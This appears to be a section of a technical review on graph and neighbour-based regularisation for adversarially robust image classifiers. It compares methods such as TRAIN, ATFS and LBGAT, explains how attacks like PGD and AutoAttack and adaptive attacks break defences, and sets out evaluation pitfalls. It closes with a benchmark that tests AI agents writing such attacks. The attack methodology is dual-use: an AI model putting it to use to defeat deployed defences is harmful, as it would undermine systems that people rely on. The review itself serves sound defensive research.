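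Kuang and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods on CIFAR and ImageNet, in tests that included PGD and AutoAttack. But their training also uses a robust auxiliary network to guide the one being trained. This guidance could improve robustness even if the alignment did nothing, so comparing the full method with earlier defences does not isolate the effect of cross-image links.

### Do the links cause the gain?

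Supervised contrastive learning pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. ATFS does the same, but adds perturbed copies as extra examples and gives an adjustable weight to the link between each image and its own copy. Its graph doesn't record which images within a class look most alike, so its results are not evidence that visual similarity between images makes a network robust. Li and colleagues compared ATFS with two self-supervised methods, but not with an ordinary supervised contrastive loss.

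Mi and colleagues did include such a loss when they compared ways of using relations between images on CIFAR-100. The last column of the table is AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified clean images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.44% | 24.81% | 41.0% |
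| With a supervised contrastive loss | 57.18% | 25.76% | 45.1% |
| With a standard network's cosine distances | 64.00% | 24.92% | 38.9% |
| With TRAIN, standard network trained beforehand | 65.15% | 24.91% | 38.2% |
| With TRAIN, both networks trained together | 66.39% | 25.81% | 38.9% |

The contrastive loss came within 0.05 points of TRAIN's accuracy under AutoAttack, so class labels were enough to match nearly all of the robustness gain. TRAIN classified many more clean images correctly, but a smaller share of them withstood the attack than with adversarial training alone. The contrastive loss lowered clean accuracy but increased this share. Adding ATFS to adversarial training also increased it on CIFAR-10, from 54.9% to 57.4%.

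TRAIN's main benefit is therefore higher clean accuracy. A natural explanation is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network is trained to imitate a "teacher". TRAIN's teacher has high clean accuracy but scores 0% under attack, so the student can't learn robustness from it. When Mi and colleagues trained the teacher beforehand, the student gained 4.71 points of clean accuracy but only 0.10 under AutoAttack. Training both networks together worked better, and they suggest that this keeps the two networks' embeddings more alike and makes the penalty easier to reduce.

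Distillation can also work without comparing different images. LBGAT, an earlier method, trains a robust network so that its logits for a perturbed image match a standard network's logits for the clean version. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in Mi and colleagues' second training setup. They took the figures for TRADES and for TRADES with LBGAT from the LBGAT paper.

| Dataset and training method | Alone | With LBGAT | With TRAIN |
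|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 48.95% | 47.27% | 50.89% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.91% | 53.14% | 53.09% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 24.81% | 25.63% | 25.81% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.87% | 29.34% | 28.25% |

TRAIN copies relations between neighbouring images, while LBGAT copies the logits of individual images. Under AutoAttack, TRAIN was clearly more accurate than LBGAT only with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With TRADES, LBGAT did as well as TRAIN on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100. TRAIN's clean accuracy was 2.3 to 5.4 points higher than LBGAT's in all four comparisons. Relations between images thus seem to help clean accuracy in a way that individual logits do not, but there is little sign that they are needed for robustness.

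A robust teacher, such as the auxiliary network in topology aligning adversarial training, raises a different problem. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) says earlier work showed that adversarial training produces robustness and distillation transfers it efficiently. The usual method, described in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), uses an adversarially trained teacher and compares it with the student on inputs that include adversarial examples. Li, Yin and colleagues note in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* that such methods have generally matched only the two networks' outputs, ignoring how the data are distributed.

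The choice of teacher alone can change accuracy by more than most of the gains from cross-image links. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports tests of many robust teachers, each with six distillation methods and a ResNet-18 student. Some teachers raised the student's average AutoAttack accuracy more than 3 points above the TRADES baseline of 46.46%, and others left it more than 3 points below. A fair test of topology alignment would keep the same auxiliary network and remove only the comparisons between images.

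### Newer ways to relate images

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have moved away from large graphs with fixed edges. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, keep only the link that seems most dangerous. For each perturbed copy, they find the image from another class whose logits are closest. They then adjust the copy's logits z using the neighbour's logits n:

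z̃ = z − λ (z·n / ‖z‖²) z

Singh and colleagues describe this as removing the projection of z onto n, which should push the two classes apart. But the printed formula subtracts a multiple of z, so it only rescales the logits. With z = (4, 1, 0), n = (1, 4, 0) and λ = 0.5, the result is about (3.06, 0.76, 0). The lead of the correct class shrinks from 3 to 2.29, which raises the label loss, so training pushes the network to widen the lead for images with a close rival. True projection removal would subtract a multiple of n and increase the lead to about 3.71. They report results competitive with leading adversarial training methods on four datasets, but the gains may come from this rescaling rather than from directly separating neighbours.

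Another approach replaces links between images with one reference point per class. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) aligns the features of perturbed images with class prototypes derived from clean data. Its tests include AutoAttack. It reports clean accuracy 0.85 points higher than the other defences on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 points higher on CIFAR-100. If each image only needs to be near the centre of its class, a network can learn this without comparing thousands of pairs.

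Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, dispense with links between different originals altogether. They make two versions of one image by ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or flipping, and attack both. Training then asks the output for a blend of the two perturbed versions to match the same blend of the outputs for the two unperturbed versions. With blending weight λ, the two quantities to match are

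f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′) and λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

Wang and colleagues also challenge the usual penalty on the distance between the embeddings of an image and its perturbed copy. That penalty is smallest when the embedding does not change at all, whereas they want the embedding to change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. The idea came from an experiment on CIFAR-10 images so close to a class boundary that a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 could change their label. Training with weaker perturbations on these images barely affected robustness but could improve clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues report a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods on three datasets, so a method can improve that balance without comparing different original images.

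### Neighbours at test time

Some methods still use neighbouring images when the network classifies a new image. *PeerNets* (2018) introduced layers that replace the features at each pixel with a weighted average of the most similar pixel features from other images, called peers (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019, *Patch-level Neighborhood Interpolation*). According to Lassance and colleagues, these layers made a 32-layer network more robust to three white-box attacks, including PGD, but they increase training time and require an arbitrary choice of which training images to keep for testing. Mondal, Jain and Siddiqi (2021), in *Mini-batch graphs for robust image classification*, average the embedding of a whole test image with those of its k nearest training images. They prove that a perturbation then changes the logits by only 1/(k + 1) as much, or one seventeenth for the 16 neighbours they use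 on CIFAR-10. The proof assumes that the neighbours stay fixed, but an attacker could change the embedding enough to bring in neighbours from the wrong class. Averaging also reduces the image's own evidence for the correct class by the same factor, so the neighbours largely decide the label. Mondal and colleagues tested robustness only with black-box attacks, so it is unclear how well the method would withstand an attacker who knows the stored images and targets the choice of neighbours.

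## When does the graph mislead the classifier?

An edge penalty helps only if the connected images share a label. An edge between an image and its own perturbed copy meets this condition by design. Edges between different images depend on a measure of similarity, and an attack can change which images count as similar. Even a correct edge can become useless if it connects to a perturbed copy that no longer fools the classifier.

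### Distances in pixel space

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. They then repeated the search with random labels, so the nearest image could belong to the same true class. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

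| Dataset | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The figures for true labels exclude a handful of duplicate images with conflicting labels, which no similarity measure could separate. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and Restricted ImageNet has duplicates labelled both "cat" and "dog".

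On CIFAR-10, if an attack moved the two closest images of different classes towards each other by 0.031 each, their perturbed copies would still be 0.150 apart. A graph that links only nodes within 0.031 of each other would therefore never join two classes. It would also have almost no links between different images. Even when labels are assigned at random, the smallest distance between images with different labels is four times the limit, and this comparison leaves out only the pairs that happen to get the same label, about a tenth of the total. Apart from near-duplicates, such as those in SVHN, each image would be linked only to its own perturbed copy.

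Longer edges would connect more images, but often images of different classes. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with true labels and 0.476 with random ones. If images of the same class were usually much closer together than images of different classes, random labels would have lowered the average far more. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) lists low accuracy on most real-world datasets as a main drawback of classifying images by their nearest neighbours in pixel space.

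Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes allow a perfectly robust classifier, which assigns each image to the nearest class. A CIFAR-10 image perturbed by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. But building this classifier requires every image in each class, and a training set contains only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2020 conference also objected that most real-world images, unlike benchmark datasets, are not curated, and doubted that their classes are well separated.

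### Attacks on neighbours in feature space

Methods that link different images by similarity therefore usually compare embeddings. Attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers show that a perturbation can easily change the neighbours found this way. Papernot and McDaniel proposed one such classifier as a defence in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). It finds the training images nearest to a new image in each layer of a network and predicts from their labels. Papernot and McDaniel tested it with an attack that moves an image's first-layer features towards those of a single image from another class.

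Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed a stronger attack. Gradient descent can't work directly on a vote among neighbours, because a training image either counts as a neighbour or doesn't. They replaced this cut-off with a smooth curve and moved the perturbed image towards many training images of one wrong class, in all layers at once. On MNIST, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.2, the earlier attack left the defence with 88.91% accuracy and theirs left it with 17.44%. Under the same limit, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier in pixel space fell only from 95.74% to 85.14%.

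Part of this difference comes from the threat model, which limits the change to each pixel value separately, while the pixel-space classifier uses straight-line distance. But the embedding was also easier to fool when the attack minimised the perturbation's straight-line length. Successful perturbations then averaged 2.16 in length for the deep classifier and 6.57 for the pixel-space one.

Sitawarin and Wagner also show the neighbours of one handwritten 6 before and after the attacks. All 20 neighbours of the clean image, five in each of four layers, are 6s. After a successful attack, the first-layer neighbours are still mostly 6s, but almost every neighbour in the final layer is a 5. Similarity graphs usually use embeddings from the end of a network, where the features best separate the classes, but this is also where the attack changed the neighbours most.

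Later attacks confirmed the weakness. *AdvKnn* (2019) estimates gradients through a differentiable approximation of the neighbour search. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), Sitawarin and Wagner improved their earlier attack by updating the list of neighbours as the image changes and by starting some searches from images of other classes. Against a classifier using the single nearest neighbour in pixel space, the old attack needed an average perturbation of 3.43, the new one 2.75 and an exact method 2.48. The old attack had therefore made the classifier look much more robust than it was. None of the three neighbour-based defences they tested was more robust than an adversarially trained network.

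These attacks had full access to the network that supplied the embeddings. In GReAT, a perturbation made for the classifier would also have to mislead DenseNet121. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured how well such perturbations transfer between ImageNet networks. With a limit of 16/256, one-step perturbations made for Inception v4 raised the error of Inception v3 from 22.0% to 43.8%. Perturbations made for Inception v3 itself raised it to 69.6%. Transfer is therefore common enough to matter, although the rate could differ in GReAT because its images, networks and perturbation limit are different.

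*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, by Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about neighbourhoods. Its method links each incoming image to clean and perturbed reference images with similar embeddings. A second network then uses the resulting graph to classify the image as clean or an attack. With a simple nearest-neighbour graph on CIFAR-10, the detector ranked an FGSM image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.54% of the time. Perturbation must therefore change an image's neighbourhood in a recognisable way, so a similarity search can't be relied on to give a perturbed copy the same neighbours as its original.

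The difference between clean and perturbed images was much less clear under an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Their embeddings overlapped considerably when plotted, although the full detector's performance stayed above 80%. A misplaced perturbed copy can therefore have a neighbourhood that looks normal.

### What a misplaced copy teaches

The label loss counteracts wrong edges between labelled images, as in the four-node example, but unlabelled images lack this protection. Suppose an unlabelled dog has two neighbours, a labelled dog with weight 0.8 and a misplaced copy of a cat with weight 0.9. The copy keeps the label "cat" from its original. Label propagation gives the unlabelled image the weighted average of its neighbours' labels, so its probability of being a cat is

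0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

If training then wrongly treats the unlabelled image as a cat, the label loss reinforces the bad edge instead of correcting it. The wrong label can also spread from that image to other unlabelled images. GReAT is vulnerable to this error if its perturbed copies take part in label propagation, but the order of steps in its algorithm doesn't make clear whether they do.

### Neighbour quality under adversarial training

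Embeddings from the classifier itself have a different problem, because training for robustness changes which images are close together. Mi and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100. They trained networks with TRADES, raising the weight of its robustness penalty from 1 to 6, and then classified each test image by a vote among the labels of its nearest training images in the last layer before the logits. The vote became less accurate as the weight rose, with either 5 or 50 neighbours.

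They attribute the fall to the pull between each clean image and its perturbed copy, because the copy often lies far from its true class and can drag the clean image away from that class too. The table gives the accuracy of a vote among 30 neighbours on clean and perturbed test images. LBGAT adds guidance from a standard network's logits.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary clean accuracy | Neighbour vote, clean | Neighbour vote, perturbed |
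|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.46% | 94.94% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.69% | 86.51% | 53.94% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.42% | 85.58% | 56.73% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with LBGAT | 81.98% | 84.57% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 77.39% | 77.07% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 60.44% | 57.17% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.50% | 52.57% | 32.17% |
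| CIFAR-100, TRADES with LBGAT | 60.43% | 61.06% | 37.52% |

The correlation does not prove that damaged neighbourhoods cause the loss of clean accuracy. The neighbour vote is within four percentage points of ordinary clean accuracy in every row, so the two may be measuring the same thing. Both use the same features, and anything that makes the classes harder to separate will lower both. Changing the penalty's weight also changes the whole network, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dragging clean images.

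Robustness and neighbourhood quality can improve together. On CIFAR-100, adding LBGAT to TRADES raised the neighbour vote's accuracy on clean images by 8.49 points and also raised accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with adversarial training, TRADES had a less accurate vote on clean images but a more accurate one on perturbed images. A graph that contains both kinds of image could therefore benefit from TRADES on the perturbed images and suffer on the clean ones.

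### Perturbed copies that go out of date

An attack makes a copy using the classifier's current weights, so the copy can become outdated as training changes them. The toy classifier from the first section scored 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄, and FGSM turned the cat (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4) into the copy (0.45, 0.65, 0.15, 0.45), which the classifier labelled a dog. Suppose training changes the score to 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 3x₄. The clean image and the old copy now both score 0.4, so the classifier labels both correctly and the edge penalty between them is zero. The old edge no longer helps to correct the classifier, even though a new attack with the same limit of 0.05 still fools it with (0.45, 0.55, 0.25, 0.45), which scores −0.1.

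To test the effect of fixed sources of perturbations, Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 on clean images and one-step perturbations. The perturbations came either from only the network being trained or from a rotation of that network and others with fixed weights. The table gives error rates on ImageNet.

| Source of training perturbations | Clean images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst attack transferred from other networks |
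|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Current network | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Current network and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Current network and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, adding training perturbations from fixed networks improved resistance to transferred attacks but weakened resistance to direct ones. With three fixed networks, only a quarter of the perturbations came from the current network. In GReAT's algorithm as printed, none do, so its resistance to direct attacks could be weaker still. This is an extrapolation, because Tramèr and colleagues did not train a network on perturbations from fixed sources alone.

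*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) uses a single fixed network to generate all the training perturbations. The trained classifier correctly labelled 66% of images perturbed using a larger network, up from 7.7%. This again measures resistance to transferred perturbations, where fixed copies should help most. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) describes a similar problem for ensembles, which combine several networks. Training each network on attacks against itself made the ensemble less robust than training on attacks against the whole ensemble.

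Fresh copies are not enough if the attack that makes them is weak. The Inception v3 network trained only on its own one-step perturbations had an error rate of 26.6% under the same attack, but 64.8% when a small random step came first. It had learned to make the one-step attack fail without becoming much harder to fool. Fixed copies made by attacking another network avoid this gradient masking because the network being trained can't influence that attack. But they did not make the network robust to stronger direct attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that its error rates under those attacks were similar to those of the network trained only on its own perturbations.

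### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to build the edges from labels, as ATFS does, so they stay correct wherever a copy's embedding lands. This requires a label for every image and can't correct wrong labels, such as those on the SVHN duplicates. It also discards the similarity information that was the reason for building a graph.

A compromise is to keep the similarity search but delete every edge between images with different labels. In the four-node example, this would remove the false edge between a′ and c. But the perturbed copies that have moved furthest from their class would lose the most edges, and some would have none left. Connecting each clean image to its own perturbed copy would fix this and add one edge per image.

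Another option is to discard nodes with suspicious neighbourhoods, but this can remove many clean images. Deep k-nearest neighbours gives each image a credibility score based on how well its neighbours' labels agree. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected MNIST images with scores below 0.1, 28% of the successful attacks still passed, and accuracy on clean images fell from 98.83% to 91.15%.

An adversarially trained network could supply embeddings that are harder to manipulate, but training it separately takes a lot of compute, and its neighbourhoods are still unreliable. With the TRADES network, the neighbour vote was right for only 56.73% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images and 32.17% of perturbed CIFAR-100 images. The graph used in training might contain fewer errors, because these were test images and the attacks targeted the network that supplied the embeddings. Clean images also have worse neighbours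 in this network than in a standard one.

Regenerating the copies with PGD keeps them relevant but means running the attack again in every epoch. Rebuilding the edges may take less compute than it seems. For a graph of 96,000 nodes with 1,024 features each, comparing every pair takes about 9 trillion additions and multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. However, if the embeddings come from the classifier itself, the embeddings of all the clean images change too. ATFS and TRAIN avoid searching the whole dataset by comparing only images in the same mini-batch, but the images most similar to a given image are usually not in its mini-batch.

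Regenerated copies can also make wrong links more common. A successful attack on the current classifier moves the copy's output into another class, and is likely to move its embedding towards that class too. A similarity search using those embeddings would then tend to link the copy to that class. Regenerated copies therefore work best with edges that don't depend on the current embedding, such as own-copy links and links based on labels.

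## Which tests can tell a robust model from one that only resists weak attacks?

A network trained on outdated perturbed copies or with wrong graph edges can still score well if the test attack is weak. Most papers on graph and pairing penalties test on CIFAR-10, and many add SVHN, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They run FGSM and PGD, often with 20 PGD steps.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Mosbach and colleagues point out that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. With perturbations limited to 16/255, their CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD, 7.0% against 400 larger steps, and 1.7% when they repeated the 400-step attack from 100 random starts.

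Athalye and colleagues note that a defender must show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Nobody can run every attack, so evaluators run several different ones and count an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 50 images are correctly classified under both, the combined accuracy is 50%.

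### How AutoAttack covers PGD's failures

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks, with all settings fixed in advance so that researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

Auto-PGD, one part of AutoAttack, adjusts the step size during the attack, whereas standard PGD keeps it fixed. It starts with large steps, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and halves the step size if it isn't. It then continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Croce and Hein found that the loss in standard PGD usually levels off after a few steps, so a high step count doesn't by itself make an attack strong.

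Another part runs Auto-PGD with a different loss. The usual label loss, cross-entropy, has almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident. Suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. Multiplying them by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but the probability of the second class falls to about e⁻³⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of logit differences:

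−(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the ratio is −3/4 before and after the multiplication, so high confidence alone can't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The third white-box attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It follows the gradients of the logits and can work where the gradient of the loss is useless. Square Attack, the black-box attack, uses no gradients. Using only the network's output scores, it makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

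The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks against each part, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. The last two networks use a modified training loss and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
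| PGD adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Modified training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three white-box attacks give nearly the same accuracy on the two adversarially trained networks, but their results differ by tens of percentage points on the others. Neither Auto-PGD with cross-entropy nor FAB would be a safe test alone, because each made one of these networks look highly robust. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without randomness and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

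AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and its designers recommend it as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has found. More restarts reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The accuracy of a defence that adds a differential-equation block to a large network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers also tried perturbations made for the network it was based on.

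### Signs of gradient masking

Comparing attacks can reveal that gradients are misleading even before a stronger attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, and the restart experiments by Mosbach and colleagues add the last one below:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks. An attack with many steps has more chances to find a damaging perturbation, so if it does worse than FGSM, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
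- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and has the gradients too, so losing to the black-box attack suggests that the gradients are unhelpful.
- Accuracy survives very large perturbations. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing to find perturbations that certainly exist.
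- Random sampling finds damaging perturbations where PGD finds none. Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing.
- Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts. On a smooth loss surface, most searches soon reach similar maxima. A continuing fall means that damaging perturbations lie where few searches reach.

These comparisons can also wrongly suggest that a network's gradients are useless to an attacker if the white-box attack runs for too few steps. Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. It reduced the logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 13.6%, compared with 27.0% under ten-step PGD. But SPSA also beat ten-step PGD on an ordinary adversarially trained network, reducing accuracy to 11.8% compared with 16.0%. PGD with 400 larger steps reduced that network's accuracy to 7.6%, so its gradients were still useful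 and ten-step PGD had been too weak.

Restarting the attack separated the two networks better. Increasing the number of starts from one to 100 cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by about an eighth, from 7.6% to 6.7%, and cut the logit-squeezing network's by three quarters.

A network without any of these signs may still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They criticise the growing habit of treating Athalye and colleagues' list as a sufficient test, because the list doesn't cover every case. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on their own evaluation checklist.

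### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Athalye and colleagues used such attacks to break most of the nine defences they examined in 2018. They identified three ways a defence can spoil gradients: it may include a step that has no useful derivative, behave randomly, or pass the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Evaluators have to handle each of these differently, so one standard attack can't test them all.

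Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, although almost all the original papers had included an adaptive test. Most of the defences were no more robust than a baseline model.

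Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Some of those papers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a quantity that poorly predicted misclassification, so even a perfect search could have missed perturbations that fooled the model.

One of their findings applies directly to graph penalties, which researchers usually add to adversarial training. Many of the papers claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training was more robust than using either alone, but many of these combinations proved less robust than adversarial training by itself. If a new component stops the training attack from finding perturbed copies that fool the network, the network never learns to resist them. A graph method must therefore beat plain adversarial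 training, not just an undefended network, under a strong attack.

### What "adaptive" means for a graph

If the graph exists only during training, an attacker doesn't need to know how it was built. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *AutoAdvExBench* about adversarial training, which has dozens of variants that differ in ways that matter for training but not for evaluation. An adaptive test should then check what the penalty did to the network. For example, a penalty on logits can change their scale, so the test should include a loss that doesn't depend on scale. A penalty on images perturbed by the training attack can roughen the loss surface, so the test needs many restarts and a gradient-free attack. AutoAttack covers much of this.

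If the classifier still uses neighbours at test time, the neighbours are part of the defence and the attack must include them. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the full defence, or something close to it, whenever possible. An evaluation that holds an image's neighbours fixed would therefore test a different classifier. The neighbour search also has no useful derivative, so standard PGD may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, as it did with k-winners-take-all.

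RobustBench generally excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image, because these tend to make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A defence that samples its neighbours at random could be excluded under this rule. It would need to be tested with an adaptive attack as well as standard AutoAttack.

### Isolating the graph's contribution

Testing with a strong attack can show that a network is robust. Showing that the graph made it robust requires comparing a series of networks that differ in one respect at a time, all tested with the same attacks.

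| Training | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training without a graph | (Starting point) |
| Own-copy links added | Reducing the difference between an image and its perturbed copy helps |
| Random links within each class added | Pulling a class together helps |
| The same number of links, but between similar images | Similarity helps beyond the class label |

The third row is a form of random rewiring, which keeps the number and weights of the edges but changes which images they join. Rewiring without regard to labels would be too easy to beat, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size and about nine in ten random edges would join different classes and harm the network. Beating that version would show only that correct labels are better than wrong ones.

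The baseline should also get as much compute as the graph-regularised model, with the extra available for more attack steps or longer training. Equal data is harder to arrange when a pretrained network supplies the graph's edges. Either the baseline should have access to the same pretrained network, or the graph should come from a network trained only on the dataset under test.

Several random seeds are necessary because most of the reported gains are small. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from the choice of images is

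√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

Adding ATFS to TRADES on the larger network gained 0.34 points, which is less than this error. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the error, but training adds more variation. In the TRADES runs described earlier, changing only the seed could halve AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Choosing a checkpoint, the saved state of the network at one point in training, by its test score can also create an apparent gain. If 20 checkpoints were equally robust and their test errors were independent, the best would score about 0.9 points too high on average. Real checkpoints share images and weights, so the bias is smaller, but it still favours whichever method had more checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on a validation set, made of images kept out of both training and the final test, removes this bias. The attack on the validation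 images must be strong too, since PGD alone ranked some of those TRADES runs in the wrong order.

### Where robust accuracy stands

The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, in a copy from April 2026, has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It is a very large WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for each image in the CIFAR-10 training set. The second entry had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack that replaced one of its components with a smoother approximation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. All top ten entries use synthetic images, directly or through the network they build on. The network trained with PGD adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, published in 2018, has 44.04% accuracy.

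Networks of the size used in most graph experiments score much lower.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (a close variant of ResNet-18) | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million synthetic | 84.59% | 55.54% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 85.71% | 52.48% |

These networks also differ in training method, so the six-point range is not due to data alone. The leaderboard doesn't list training compute, which makes it a poor guide to efficiency.

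Methods that use cross-image links score below comparable RobustBench entries. ATFS with TRADES reached 48.66% on a ResNet-18, almost four points below the leaderboard entry without extra data. TRAIN with TRADES reached 54.70% on a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 58.04% for the best entry with that architecture and no extra data. The links might still improve the stronger training methods on the leaderboard, but their published gains are measured against weaker baselines.

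RobustBench also lists a ResNet-18 trained with manifold regularisation, the family of methods that includes graph penalties. It has 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy. Jin and Rinard's network is a different model and was far more robust.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. No robust network matched its ordinary counterpart, and the gaps ranged from 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where a direct comparison was available.

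### Automating the evaluation

Recent tools are designed to automate the judgement that a good evaluation needs. *Auto-ART* includes a testing framework that screens for gradient masking before running its main attacks. Among other checks, it measures how far PGD stopped from a maximum of the loss and compares white-box with black-box results, using a threshold of 0.15 for the difference. If that means 15 percentage points, it is looser than the 8-point limit in the study of unstable TRADES runs. The framework also measures perturbations in three ways, because a network trained against one kind of limit may fail under another. *Auto-ART* reports tests on ten RobustBench networks with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

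*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can write adaptive attacks. An AI agent receives a defence's code, a working version of its classifier, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but got the defences from only 46 to run, because of missing documentation and outdated software.

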